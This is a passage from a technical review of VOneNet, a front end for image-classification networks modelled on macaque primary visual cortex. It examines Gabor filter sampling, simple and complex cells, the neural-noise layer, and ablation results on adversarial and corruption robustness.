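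Dapello and colleagues print the last factor of the formula as cos(2πf + φ), without the position x_r. This must be a misprint, because the cosine would have the same value at every pixel and the filter would be a smooth blob with no stripes. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019) and *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (Morita and Okuno, 2026) use the same kind of Gabor function and include the position inside the cosine.

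### A filter that fits its kernel and one that does not

VOneNet stores each filter in a kernel, or grid of weights, of 25 by 25 pixels, which extends 12 pixels from its center pixel in each direction. At 28 pixels per degree, a filter of 2 cycles per degree has a cycle of 14 pixels. If its envelope has a standard deviation of 0.25 cycles along both axes, that is 3.5 pixels. A filter of 0.5 cycles per degree with the same widths in cycles is four times as large, with a cycle of 56 pixels and a standard deviation of 14 pixels.

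The table gives the weights of both filters at zero phase, along a line through the center perpendicular to the stripes. Each weight is a fraction of the center weight.

| Distance from center (pixels) | 2 cycles per degree | 0.5 cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.79 |
| 7 | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The finer filter fits in the kernel, with a light stripe in the middle, a weaker dark stripe on each side, and almost no weight at the kernel's edge. The coarser filter's dark stripes would be about 20 pixels from the center, well outside the kernel. Only about 39 percent of its envelope lies inside the kernel, and every weight there is positive.

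This changes what the coarse filter detects. At zero phase, a uniformly bright patch drives the 2-cycle filter 58 percent as strongly as a grating of the right frequency whose light stripes are equally bright. The patch drives the cut-off filter about 20 percent more strongly than the grating does, so this filter measures local brightness more than stripes. At a phase of 90 degrees, the cut-off filter is light on one side and dark on the other, so it still detects broad edges.

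If the kernel must cover three standard deviations on each side of a filter's center, filters with a width of 0.25 cycles fit only at spatial frequencies of about 1.7 cycles per degree or above, and those with a width of 0.5 cycles fit only at about 3.4 or above. The 0.5-cycle filter in the table would need a kernel 85 pixels across, which would require nearly 12 times as many multiplications at each position.

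### Settings from macaque neurons

Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's settings, except phase, from published distributions. Orientation and spatial frequency come from recordings of macaque V1 neurons serving the center of gaze, which Russell De Valois and colleagues published in 1982. The two widths come from measurements of macaque simple cells that Dario Ringach published in 2002. Dapello and colleagues drew the widths as a pair, so that combinations common in real neurons are also common in the model. Every phase from 0 to 360 degrees is equally likely.

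VOneNet's filter bank includes only spatial frequencies below 5.6 cycles per degree, where one cycle covers five pixels, because of the resolution of the images. It also includes only filters wider than 0.1 cycles. Filter sizes and frequencies still vary more than tenfold. Ordinary networks often learn Gabor-like filters in their first layer too, but their kernels are smaller, so the filters can't vary much in size.

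Each filter processes only one color channel (red, green or blue), so no single filter can compare red with green. The trained transition layer has to make these comparisons by combining the outputs of several filters, whereas each filter in ResNet50's first layer can combine all three channels.

The network applies each filter at every fourth pixel in each direction (a stride of four), which produces the VOneBlock's 56 by 56 grid. Kernels at neighboring positions share 21 of their 25 columns, so the filters cover every part of the image several times.

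Basing the filter settings on macaque measurements makes the bank a better model of V1. The VOneBlock explained 37.5 percent of the variance in the V1 recordings described earlier, more than any network with standard ImageNet training. With filter settings from an earlier Gabor model by Santiago Cadena and colleagues, it explained 29.6 percent. Because a better match to V1 does not guarantee more robustness, Dapello and colleagues also changed the distributions of the filter settings and retrained the network.

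### Removing coarse or fine filters

Dapello and colleagues made one version of VOneResNet50 without filters above 2 cycles per degree and one without filters below that frequency. In a third version, they drew all the filter settings uniformly from the same ranges instead of from the macaque distributions. All three versions kept the original number of channels. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original VOneResNet50, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

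| Change to the filter bank | Clean images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Uniform sampling | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

All three effects on white-box accuracy are small compared with the 34.7 points that the complete front end adds to ResNet50. Removing either half of the frequency range leaves most of that gain in place.

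The fine filters matter most for clean images. Without them, no filter is tuned to patterns finer than 14 pixels per cycle, which probably makes similar categories harder to tell apart. Lower clean accuracy may also explain most of the loss under attack, since VOneResNet50 keeps 71 percent of its clean accuracy under attack and the version without fine filters keeps nearly the same share. Removing the coarse filters lowers the share to 69 percent, although the white-box loss behind that figure varied by 1.1 points between runs.

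Removing either the fine or the coarse filters reduced accuracy more under the three stronger attacks than under the three weaker ones. Without fine filters, accuracy fell by 4.7 to 5.5 points under the stronger attacks and by 2.2 to 2.6 under the weaker ones. Without coarse filters, it fell by 1.8 to 3.1 points under the stronger attacks and by less than one point under the weaker ones.

The gain on corrupted images comes mainly from noise and blur, while some other corruptions become harder. These opposing effects partly cancel out in the perturbation mean, which falls by about one point whether the fine or the coarse filters are removed, even though removing the fine filters changes the network much more.

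Removing VOneNet's fine filters lowered its white-box accuracy, which suggests that they are not a major weakness. Kong and colleagues, however, suggest that the visual system gains robustness by not encoding high spatial frequencies, and that training networks to rely more on lower ones might help. In their analysis, fine features accounted for slightly less of the variation in responses across images in adversarially trained networks.

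The experiment does not test the finest patterns, though. Kong and colleagues found many units in ordinary networks that preferred the highest frequency they tested, 56 cycles per image. On VOneNet's scale of 8 degrees per image, that is 7 cycles per degree, above the 5.6 limit of every version of the filter bank. Leaving out filters for such patterns might contribute to robustness, but the experiment cannot show this because none of its three changes adds them. The cut at 2 cycles per degree is also gradual, because a filter with few stripes responds to a broad range of frequencies. A filter centered at 2 cycles per degree with a width of 0.25 cycles still gives 61 percent of its peak response at about 3.3 cycles per degree.

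Variety in spatial frequency may help networks recognize objects at new distances, apart from any effect on attacks. Morita and Okuno placed fixed Gabor filters in front of several networks, trained them on objects photographed from one distance, and tested them at other distances. AlexNet averaged 61.9 percent accuracy without the filters and 66.3 percent with two sets of filters that differed in phase but not in scale. Changing one set to a coarser scale raised accuracy to 68.6 percent. The filters made no significant difference to a deeper network, ResNet18, and the researchers did not test any attacks.

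### The number of channels

Dapello and colleagues expected the front end to need many channels, because covering every combination of orientation, frequency, phase and size should take many filters. The channel-count test described earlier confirmed this for clean and corrupted images, but the versions with only 64 and 128 channels resisted attacks best, so a sparse sample of V1's filters is evidently enough to defend against attacks.

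The noise layer may explain this. Each unit has its own random noise, so later layers can average some of it away by combining many units that respond to similar patterns. Averaging 16 times as many of these units cuts the random error to a quarter, which might also let small adversarial changes pass through more easily. Testing different channel counts with the noise switched off could support or rule out this explanation, but Dapello and colleagues do not report such a test.

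### Biological and uniform sampling

In the 2020 experiment, uniform sampling raised average accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. The largest change was a gain of 3.0 points under the L-infinity attack at 1/255. Of the six altered front ends tested, only the uniformly sampled one did not significantly lower the perturbation mean. The macaque distributions therefore do not explain VOneResNet50's robustness to white-box attacks.

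Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) reached a different conclusion about common corruptions in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They built two versions of VOneResNet18, which has a smaller back end than VOneResNet50. Both versions had 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels, no noise layer, and the same range for each filter setting. They based the biological version's settings on macaque measurements, including a correlation between a filter's size in cycles and its spatial frequency. For the uniform version, they drew each setting independently from a uniform distribution.

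The researchers trained four copies of each version, and of an ordinary ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet. They treated the 64-pixel images as spanning 2 degrees, which gives 32 pixels per degree, close to the original 28. They reduced the stride from four to two to keep the grid of responses from becoming too small. The corruption column below shows the average of their results for the 15 corruption types.

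| Model | Clean images (%) | Common corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.7 | 22.1 |
| VOneResNet18, uniform sampling | 55.7 | 21.8 |
| VOneResNet18, biological sampling | 56.6 | 23.9 |

Barbulescu and colleagues report that uniform sampling lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 8.72 percent. This is a relative drop, equal to about 2.1 percentage points. The biological version did better on all 15 corruption types.

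The two studies' results are closer than this percentage makes them look. In the 2020 experiment, uniform sampling lowered corruption accuracy by 1.1 points, a relative drop of about 3 percent. VOneResNet50 had gained only 1.2 points over ResNet50 on corruptions, so uniform sampling removed nearly all of that gain, as it did in VOneResNet18. Both studies are consistent with the macaque distributions accounting for the small average gain on corruptions. Only the 2020 study tested attacks, and the distributions made little difference against them.

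### Which filters influence the later layers

To find out why the two versions differed, Barbulescu and colleagues sorted the filters into groups by cell type, spatial frequency and width across the stripes. They then estimated each group's effect on the rest of the network by multiplying three quantities:

$$\text{downstream impact}=N\times\bar{a}\times\overline{|w|}$$

N is the number of channels in the group. The second factor, ā, is their mean response to a batch of 1,000 images, and the third is the mean size of their weights in the trained transition layer.

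When both versions contained the same kind of filter, the transition layer gave it similar weights (r = 0.75 across 19 groups), and the filters' responses were also similar. But downstream impact was not significantly correlated between the versions (r = 0.18 across 30 groups), because the versions contained very different numbers of each kind of filter.

In the uniform version, much of the impact came from filters with very high frequencies and very small widths. The biological version had almost none of these, and its impact came mostly from filters with medium to high frequencies and medium widths. One sentence in the paper's results attributes the uniform version's impact to filters with large widths, but the discussion and the finding that small, high-frequency filters gave the largest responses both support small widths.

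The VOneNet formula may explain why these small filters are so influential. At 11.3 cycles per degree, the top of the range that Barbulescu and colleagues used, a width of 0.1 cycles gives a standard deviation of only 0.28 pixels, so the filter covers a single pixel and has no stripes. The formula divides by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives that pixel a weight of about 2 at zero phase. This filter would respond to a uniformly bright patch about seven times as strongly as a filter with a width of 0.25 cycles that fits the kernel. It would also pass noise in its pixel straight to the later layers, whereas a wider filter averages over many pixels.

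This could help explain why uniform sampling did more harm in VOneResNet18. The 2020 experiment limited frequencies to 5.6 cycles per degree, about half the limit in the later study. Its most extreme filter would have a center weight of about 0.64, roughly a third of the later study's.

The noise layer might also contribute to the difference. The 2020 models were trained with noise in every response, which may have made their later layers less dependent on individual filters. Barbulescu and colleagues removed the noise to simplify the comparison, so their result may not hold for a complete VOneNet. The two studies also used different image sizes and back ends. Separating the effects of these factors would require experiments that change one at a time.

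Barbulescu and colleagues argue that biological sampling does not simply suppress fine detail, because both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the biological version performs slightly better on clean images. But their own analysis shows that the biological version relies more on larger filters tuned to somewhat lower frequencies, so the similar filter counts do not rule out suppression of fine detail.

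The experiment also does not fully support the word "necessary" in their title. They compared the macaque distributions with only one alternative, a uniform version that included filters unlike those of typical V1 neurons. Removing only the smallest high-frequency filters from the uniform version might recover most of the lost accuracy. If it did, avoiding a few badly shaped filters would matter more than closely matching V1. Downstream impact is not a test of this, because it measures how much a group contributes to the later layers, not whether the contribution is harmful.

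### Learned Gabor layers

The value of the biological settings can also be tested by keeping the Gabor form but learning the parameters during training. Pérez and colleagues replaced up to the first three convolutional layers with Gabor layers in four networks, using small-image datasets that included handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They fixed the rotation angles at even intervals and trained the frequency, phase, shape and strength of the filters. The Gabor layers had simple rectification, which sets negative responses to zero, but no complex cells or neural noise.

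These networks were consistently more robust than the originals and kept high accuracy on clean images. Their filters were not based on macaque data, so this result is further evidence that a Gabor layer can help without matching the measured distributions. However, the gain may not come only from the Gabor shape, because the new layers also change the network's structure by filtering each input channel separately and then mixing the results with a 1 by 1 convolution.

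Pérez and colleagues also added a term to the training loss to make the filters less sensitive to small changes. They based it on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. For a single filter, this constant cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The cosine in a Gabor filter is never larger than 1 in size, which leaves only the envelope:

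$$L\leq\sum_{m}e^{-\sigma^2m^2}\sum_{n}e^{-\sigma^2\gamma^2n^2}$$

Here m and n are positions across and along the stripes, and γ sets the shape of the envelope. In this formula, a larger σ makes the filter narrower, the opposite of its effect in VOneNet. As σ grows, every weight except the central one shrinks toward zero and the limit falls toward 1, so the added term rewards large σ.

This pushes the filters toward single pixels and away from the striped receptive fields of V1, yet Pérez and colleagues report that it consistently improved robustness. Their result does not necessarily conflict with the harm that tiny filters may do in the uniform VOneResNet18, because the two formulas scale narrow filters differently. VOneNet divides by the size of the envelope, which gives a narrow filter a larger central weight, while the formula from Pérez and colleagues omits this division. Their limit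 also leaves out the learned strength of each filter, which training could increase to offset the narrower envelope.

The largest improvement they report is almost 18 percent, on certain networks, under L-infinity attacks with a radius of 8/255. That radius is eight times the largest L-infinity radius in the VOneNet benchmark, but the two are hard to compare because the images differ in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, while the images that VOneResNet50 classifies have 150,528. In a linear model with weights of equal size, changing every value in the small image by 8/255 would move the score only about a sixth as far as changing every value in the large one by 1/255. The result therefore does not show that learned Gabor layers would protect an ImageNet network at radii where VOneResNet50 fails.

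Pérez and colleagues added a faster form of adversarial training to networks with Gabor layers, which improved robustness further. The two methods can therefore work together, at least on small images and without neural noise. The combination remains untested for the original VOneNet.

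## Simple-cell and complex-cell responses

The next stage of the VOneBlock converts the filter outputs, which can be negative, into nonnegative firing rates. It uses one rule for its 256 simple-cell channels and another for its 256 complex-cell channels.

A simple cell keeps positive outputs and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$S=\max(0,\;a_{\varphi})$$

Here a_φ is the output of a Gabor filter with phase φ. Most convolutional networks also use this rule, called rectification, as does the ResNet50 block that the VOneBlock replaces.

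A complex cell combines two filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle:

$$C=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{a_{\varphi}^{2}+a_{\varphi+90^{\circ}}^{2}}$$

Dividing by the square root of two makes C the root mean square of the two outputs. Neuroscientists call this way of combining them the energy model. C measures how much contrast the image has at the filter's orientation and spatial frequency, regardless of where the light and dark stripes fall.

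Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools the responses of several simple cells with different phases, an explanation that *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes alongside the energy model. The two accounts can give the same result. With four simple cells at phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the sum of their squared responses equals the sum of squares in the formula for C. If the phases are unevenly spaced, the match is only approximate.

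### A grating moving under the filter

The 2-cycle filter from the previous section has vertical stripes that repeat every 14 pixels when its orientation is 0 degrees. Suppose a grating with the same orientation and frequency moves left under this filter, and the filter's output is 1 when their light stripes line up. The table covers one full cycle of the grating's movement.

| Shift (pixels) | First filter | Second filter | Simple cell | Complex cell |
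|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 7 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 10.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The simple cell is silent for half of the cycle. The complex cell's response stays the same because the two outputs trace a cosine and a sine, whose squares always add up to 1.

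The complex response in the VOneBlock is only approximately constant as the stripes shift. For a filter 0.25 cycles wide, it stays within 1 percent of its average. The narrowest filters, 0.1 cycles wide, cover so little of a stripe that their strongest response is about 2.7 times their weakest.

A complex cell's response also depends on where a pattern is in the image. If a single thin line replaces the grating and the filter has a width of 0.25 cycles, the response falls to 61 percent of its peak when the line is 3.5 pixels from the filter's center, and to 14 percent at 7 pixels. The response therefore still indicates roughly where the line is, but not its exact position within the receptive field.

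### What each type keeps and discards

Unlike a simple cell's response, a complex cell's response does not depend on an edge's exact position or on which side is lighter. If a dark line on a gray background replaces a light one, the complex cell responds the same way, but a simple cell that responded to the light line stops firing.

A front end with only complex cells would respond identically to a photograph and its negative, before noise is added. VOneNet shifts pixel values so that mid-gray is zero, so a negative reverses the sign of every filter output, and the complex cells remove that sign by squaring. Inverting only the red channel also leaves the responses unchanged, because each filter processes a single color channel, so the front end could not distinguish yellow and black stripes from green and red ones.

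The VOneBlock includes both simple and complex cells because both contribute to V1's output, but the equal split between them is a design choice rather than a measured ratio.

The sharp division into two types is also a simplification, at least for mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained a network to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed as much as possible while each still producing, according to the network, at least 85 percent of the neuron's maximum response. For a simulated simple cell these images are almost identical, while for a simulated complex cell they can be stripes of any phase. The 10,228 real neurons covered the whole range between the two, and only a small subset closely resembled complex cells. Many had a receptive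 field in which one part preferred a fixed pattern and the other responded to shifted versions of a texture, a combination that neither VOneNet's simple-cell rule nor its complex-cell rule describes.

### Removing one type of cell

To find out what each cell type contributes, Dapello and colleagues trained one version of VOneResNet50 with only simple cells and another with only complex cells. Both versions kept 512 channels and the noise layer. The table shows the change in accuracy from the standard model, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

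| Change | Clean images | White-box attacks | Three weaker attacks | Three stronger attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −7.5 | +0.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

Complex cells help mainly against adversarial attacks. Removing them lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points under the stronger L1 attack, 7.2 under the stronger L2 attack and 7.9 under the stronger L-infinity attack. The front end without complex cells still kept about 87 percent of the complete version's accuracy gain over ResNet50 under white-box attacks.

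Complex cells gave about the same proportional protection against weaker and stronger attacks, even though removing them lowered accuracy more under the stronger ones. On average, the standard model's accuracy was 7.9 points lower under the weaker attacks than on clean images, and 33.4 points lower under the stronger ones. Without complex cells, these losses were 10.1 and 41.7 points, or 28 and 25 percent larger.

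Simple cells matter mainly for corrupted images. Removing them lowered corruption accuracy to about 35.2 percent, below the 38.8 percent of an ordinary ResNet50. Lower clean accuracy explains only about a quarter of the drop caused by removing them, assuming the same share of clean accuracy survives corruption. But it explains most of the loss in white-box accuracy, since attacks lowered the accuracy of the version without simple cells by 8.5 points at the weaker strength and 32.5 at the stronger, almost the same as for the standard VOneNet.

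Removing the simple cells reduced clean accuracy surprisingly little, given that the model without them can't distinguish a photograph from its negative. Most ImageNet categories evidently remain recognizable from the arrangement of contrast, without information about which side of an edge is lighter.

With only three training runs, some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the three-run average. The interval for the white-box loss without complex cells is 1.8 to 7.2 points. The intervals for the 2.0-point white-box loss without simple cells and the 0.6-point corruption gain without complex cells both include zero. The 4.8-point corruption loss without simple cells is much more certain, with an interval of 3.6 to 6.0 points.

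Dapello and colleagues ran these tests only with a ResNet50 back end. Using a ResNet18 back end and smaller images, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) also found in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* that simple cells, but not complex cells, help with corruptions. But the back end can change how much the whole VOneBlock helps. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, the VOneBlock raised accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 10.3 percent with ResNet18 but only 2.8 percent with VGG16, an older design. The effects of each cell type might also depend on the back end.

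### Why complex cells might help against attacks

In the ablation, replacing complex cells with simple ones made the network easier to attack. Dapello and colleagues did not test why, so the explanations below are conjectures.

Complex cells tolerate changes in phase, so an attacker who shifts a faint stripe pattern by a pixel or two hardly affects them, although the shift changes the responses of many simple cells. The 2024 study of pre-cortical vision similarly suggests that the VOneBlock provides "spatial and polarity invariance", though it does not test either property separately. Complex cells are the VOneBlock's only source of this tolerance, because it has no pooling step like the one in the ResNet50 layers it replaces.

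Overall, though, complex cells are as sensitive to small changes as simple cells. A simple cell passes on all of a small change in its filter's output when it is active and none when it is silent. A complex cell is always active in the grating example, and it passes on at most 71 percent of a small change in its pair of filter outputs. If the grating is equally likely to be in any position, the average squared sensitivity is one half for both types. Any advantage from phase tolerance must therefore come from which changes the complex cells do not respond to.

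The later layers could also recover some phase tolerance from simple cells alone. In the grating example, the sum of four simple-cell responses with phases a quarter cycle apart stays between 1 and 1.41 as the grating moves. The trained transition layer can compute sums like this, although the randomly drawn filters rarely include four that match exactly. This may be one reason the version without complex cells remained fairly robust.

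Another possibility is that complex cells make the attack less effective without making the network correspondingly more robust. When both filter outputs are close to zero, a tiny change in the image can turn a complex cell's gradient by 90 degrees or more, so PGD may step in a direction that is no longer useful. Rectification also hinders PGD, since a silent simple cell has zero gradient, but ordinary networks have the same problem.

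The Brendel-Bethge check described earlier is some evidence against this explanation, because its results agreed with those of well-tuned PGD on a model with complex cells. But that attack also uses gradients, and the researchers did not report running it on the version without complex cells. If tuning PGD at 1/255 had less effect on that version than on the standard model, the 7.9-point gap between them would shrink.

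### Why simple cells might help with corrupted images

A front end made only of complex cells discards information that may be more useful when an image is damaged. If fog or blur has removed the fine detail, knowing which side of a broad edge is lighter, or how its colors line up, could help separate similar categories.

Complex cells may also handle random pixel noise badly. In a blank area, noise makes the filter outputs vary around zero with standard deviation s. The average response is 0.40s for a simple cell and 0.89s for a complex cell, so the complex cell gives a stronger false signal of contrast. Later layers can cancel part of the false signal from simple cells by subtracting the responses of cells with opposite phases, which recovers the original filter output. They can't do this with complex cells, because those responses don't preserve the output's sign. Noise can't fully explain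 why removing simple cells lowers accuracy, because accuracy also fell on images without added noise.

### A replacement that changes two things

Each ablation removes one type of cell and doubles the number of the other, so the result could reflect either change. The 4.8-point corruption loss, for example, might come from losing 256 simple-cell channels or gaining 256 complex-cell channels. Removing channels without replacing them would not solve the problem, because the total number of channels also affects accuracy. Training a series of models with different proportions of the two types would show whether accuracy changes steadily or a small number of each type is enough.

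The replacement probably also changes the amount of noise. The VOneBlock adds more noise to stronger responses, so in the grating example it would add more to the complex cell, whose average response is 0.71, than to the simple cell, whose average is 0.32. Barbulescu and colleagues found a related difference in VOneBlocks without noise, where simple cells responded considerably more sparsely than complex cells. Sparse responses are strong for a few images and weak for the rest. Dapello and colleagues left the rest of the model unmodified in each ablation, so a front end made only of simple cells may have had less noise as well as less phase tolerance.

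The results without complex cells fit this explanation well. Removing the noise layer also lowers accuracy under white-box attack and raises accuracy on clean and corrupted images, though by larger amounts. The results without simple cells fit less well, because more noise should have made that version more resistant to attack, yet attacks reduced its accuracy by nearly the same amount. Dapello and colleagues did not repeat the two replacements with the noise off, or with the noise adjusted to the same average level, which would separate the effect of the cell types from that of the noise.

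## The neural-noise layer

The last stage of the VOneBlock adds random variation to every simple-cell and complex-cell response, as the Poisson step does in the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model. Removing this stage affected accuracy under attack far more than removing any other part of the front end that Dapello and colleagues tested.

### Scaling responses to spike counts

In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, so the size of the noise relative to the response depends on the response's units. A response of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of the response, while a response of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than three times the response. The layer therefore has to convert the cell responses to realistic spike counts before it adds noise.

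Dapello and colleagues matched the responses to those of a population of V1 neurons in a 25-millisecond window. In that time the neurons fired 0.324 spikes on average in response to an image, and 0.073 spikes without one. The second figure is their spontaneous activity. The layer scales each response, adds the noise and then reverses the scaling:

$$R=ar+b,\qquad R_s=R+\sqrt{R}\,z,\qquad r_s=\frac{R_s-b}{a}$$

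Here r is the response of a simple or complex cell, R is the same response in spikes, and r_s is the output. The layer draws z from a standard normal distribution, separately for each unit and each pass. The constants a and b give the model neurons the right average response and spontaneous activity. In the released code they are 0.35 and 0.07, according to *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*.

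Reversing the scaling returns the outputs to a range in which ordinary networks train well, but it does not reduce the noise relative to the response. Combining the three steps gives

$$r_s=r+\frac{\sqrt{ar+b}}{a}\,z$$

With the released constants, a response of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.324 spikes, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.63, more than twice the response. A unit that does not respond to the image still has noise with a standard deviation of 0.76, because the baseline b represents spontaneous firing. The baseline also keeps the gradient finite. The derivative given earlier, 1 + z/(2√R), would grow without limit as R approached zero, but R never falls below 0.07.

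In spikes, the response divided by the standard deviation of its noise is

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R}}=\sqrt{R}$$

The table gives this ratio for spontaneous activity, the average response to an image in 25 milliseconds, and the average response in 200 milliseconds (1.38 spikes). The last two columns compare the layer's Gaussian noise with true Poisson counts.

| Mean response (spikes) | Signal divided by noise | Gaussian value below zero | Poisson count of zero |
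|---|---|---|---|
| 0.073 | 0.27 | 39% | 93% |
| 0.324 | 0.57 | 28% | 72% |
| 1.38 | 1.17 | 12% | 25% |

A typical unit's output therefore contains more noise than signal. The network still labels 71.7 percent of clean images correctly, presumably because the back end can combine many units with similar filters.

The Gaussian noise has the same mean and variance as Poisson noise but a different shape. A real neuron that averages 0.324 spikes usually fires none, sometimes one, and rarely more, but the model neuron can output any value, including negative ones. Dapello and colleagues accepted this difference to keep the gradient usable. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes a whole-number spike count, so true Poisson noise would give PGD a gradient of zero.

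### The length of the time window

Nobody knows how long the brain spends adding up V1 responses when it recognizes an image, so the 25-millisecond window is a fairly arbitrary choice. Dapello and colleagues tried windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds and found only small effects on accuracy. They kept the shortest because white-box accuracy tended to be slightly higher with shorter windows.

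The spike counts help explain why the effect is small. Lengthening the window from 25 to 200 milliseconds roughly doubles the ratio of signal to noise, from 0.57 to 1.17. But a longer window also collects more spontaneous spikes, which carry no information about the image. After subtracting spontaneous activity from the signal, the ratio is 0.44 at 25 milliseconds, 0.63 at 50, 0.74 at 100 and 0.68 at 200. Single units are unreliable at all four window lengths, so the experiment does not test the effect of very low noise.

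### Removing the noise

When Dapello and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 without the noise, white-box accuracy fell by 30.6 percentage points. Removing the complex cells caused the next largest loss of any ablation, 4.5 points. Without noise, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on clean images and by 1.5 points on corrupted ones, though the effect on corrupted images varied greatly by corruption type.

The last column below is arithmetic: it subtracts the reported loss from the accuracy of the complete model.

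| Attack and radius | Complete VOneResNet50 (%) | Change without noise (points) | Accuracy without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1/1020 | 61.9 | −32.2 | 29.7 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 30.3 | −29.2 | 1.1 |
| L2, 0.15 | 65.3 | −21.6 | 43.7 |
| L2, 0.6 | 44.3 | −40.1 | 4.2 |
| L1, 40 | 64.2 | −23.7 | 40.5 |
| L1, 160 | 40.4 | −36.5 | 3.9 |
| Average | 51.1 | −30.6 | 20.5 |

The V1 features alone therefore reach about 20.5 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for an ordinary ResNet50. This 4.1-point gain is about 12 percent of the complete front end's 34.7-point gain.

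Most of this small gain comes from the three weaker attacks, on which the noise-free VOneResNet50 averages 38 percent. ResNet50 averages at most about 33 percent on them, and that assumes it scores zero on the three stronger attacks. The noise-free model averages only 3 percent on the stronger attacks. At 1/255 in L-infinity, where the attacker may change each color value by one brightness level, it is hardly better than ResNet50, which scored 0.8 percent in the tuned test on 500 images. Filters and cell responses modeled on V1 do not stop this attack by themselves.

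The noise also accounts for most of the accuracy the front end loses on clean images. By the same subtraction, the version without noise reaches 74.3 percent, 1.3 points below ResNet50, while the complete version is 3.9 points below.

Su and Kempe repeated the noise ablation on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer back end and an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 9.5 percent with the noise and 0.9 percent without it. The 9.5 percent still indicates slight robustness, even though random guessing would score 10 percent, because a successful attack drives accuracy towards zero.

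Su and Kempe also tested the noise without scaling responses to V1 spike counts, by setting a to 1 and b to 0 so that the variance equaled the unscaled response. Accuracy under PGD fell to 0.7 percent. They conclude that the scaling seems indispensable, but removing it also weakens the noise. With the released constants, scaling makes the noise at any given response at least 1.7 times as large, and only the scaled version adds noise to silent units. Without scaling, clean accuracy rose from 58.7 to 63.4 percent, close to the 64.4 percent of the model without any noise. The loss of robustness may therefore come from the weaker noise rather than from no longer matching macaque spike counts.

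Several later studies left the noise out of the VOneBlock. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* removed it when adapting the block to Tiny ImageNet, as Barbulescu and colleagues had done. These studies' results on corrupted images reflect the V1 features alone and provide little evidence about how robust a complete VOneNet is to attacks.

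### Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50

The ablation doesn't show whether the noise helps without the V1 features. To test this, Dapello and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet50 with the noise layer after its first block. They scaled the block's responses to V1 spike counts, as before, and kept the noise on during training and use.

Adding the noise to ResNet50 made it considerably more robust, but the gain in perturbation mean was less than half that of the complete VOneResNet50. The VOneNet paper also reports that the noise contributes more than twice as much when combined with the V1 features. The noise adds 14.6 points to the perturbation mean in VOneResNet50, so it must add less than 7.3 in ResNet50. The table shows the four combinations of V1 features and noise. Its figures for noise alone and V1 features alone come from this arithmetic.

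| First stage | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50's trained first block | 27.6 | below 34.9 |
| V1 features | 31.0 | 45.6 |

The V1 features alone add 3.4 points and the noise alone adds less than 7.3, but together they add 18.0. Dapello and colleagues call this a supralinear interaction, meaning that the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that noise of this kind gives the same protection wherever a network has it. It does not show that the features and the noise interact in any deeper way, because accuracy at a fixed radius can exaggerate an interaction. Suppose a network resists changes of up to 0.3 units on some image, each ingredient raises that limit by 0.4, and the attacker can change the image by up to 1 unit. Either ingredient alone raises the limit to 0.7, so the attack still succeeds, but both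 together raise it to 1.1 and the attack fails. Accuracy therefore improves only when both are present, even though their effects on the limit just add. A better test would compare the radius that each of the four networks withstands at the same accuracy.

The comparison also does not show that the features have to resemble V1. ResNet50's first block has fewer channels and smaller filters than the VOneBlock, and its weights change during training. If the scaling stays fixed, training can raise the block's signal-to-noise ratio by enlarging its responses, which the VOneBlock's fixed weights prevent. The noise grows only with the square root of the responses, so a fourfold increase in the responses doubles the ratio.

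Comparing V1-like filters with fixed filters that do not resemble V1 would separate the effect of fixed weights from that of biological features. Su and Kempe tried noise with fixed random filters, and later work tried other filters.

### How noise can hide a small change

Noise can protect a network by making the response to an attacked image hard to distinguish from a noisy response to the clean one. For example, an attack might raise a unit's average response from 0.324 to 0.374 spikes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, someone who saw one noisy response would correctly guess whether the image was attacked about 52 percent of the time.

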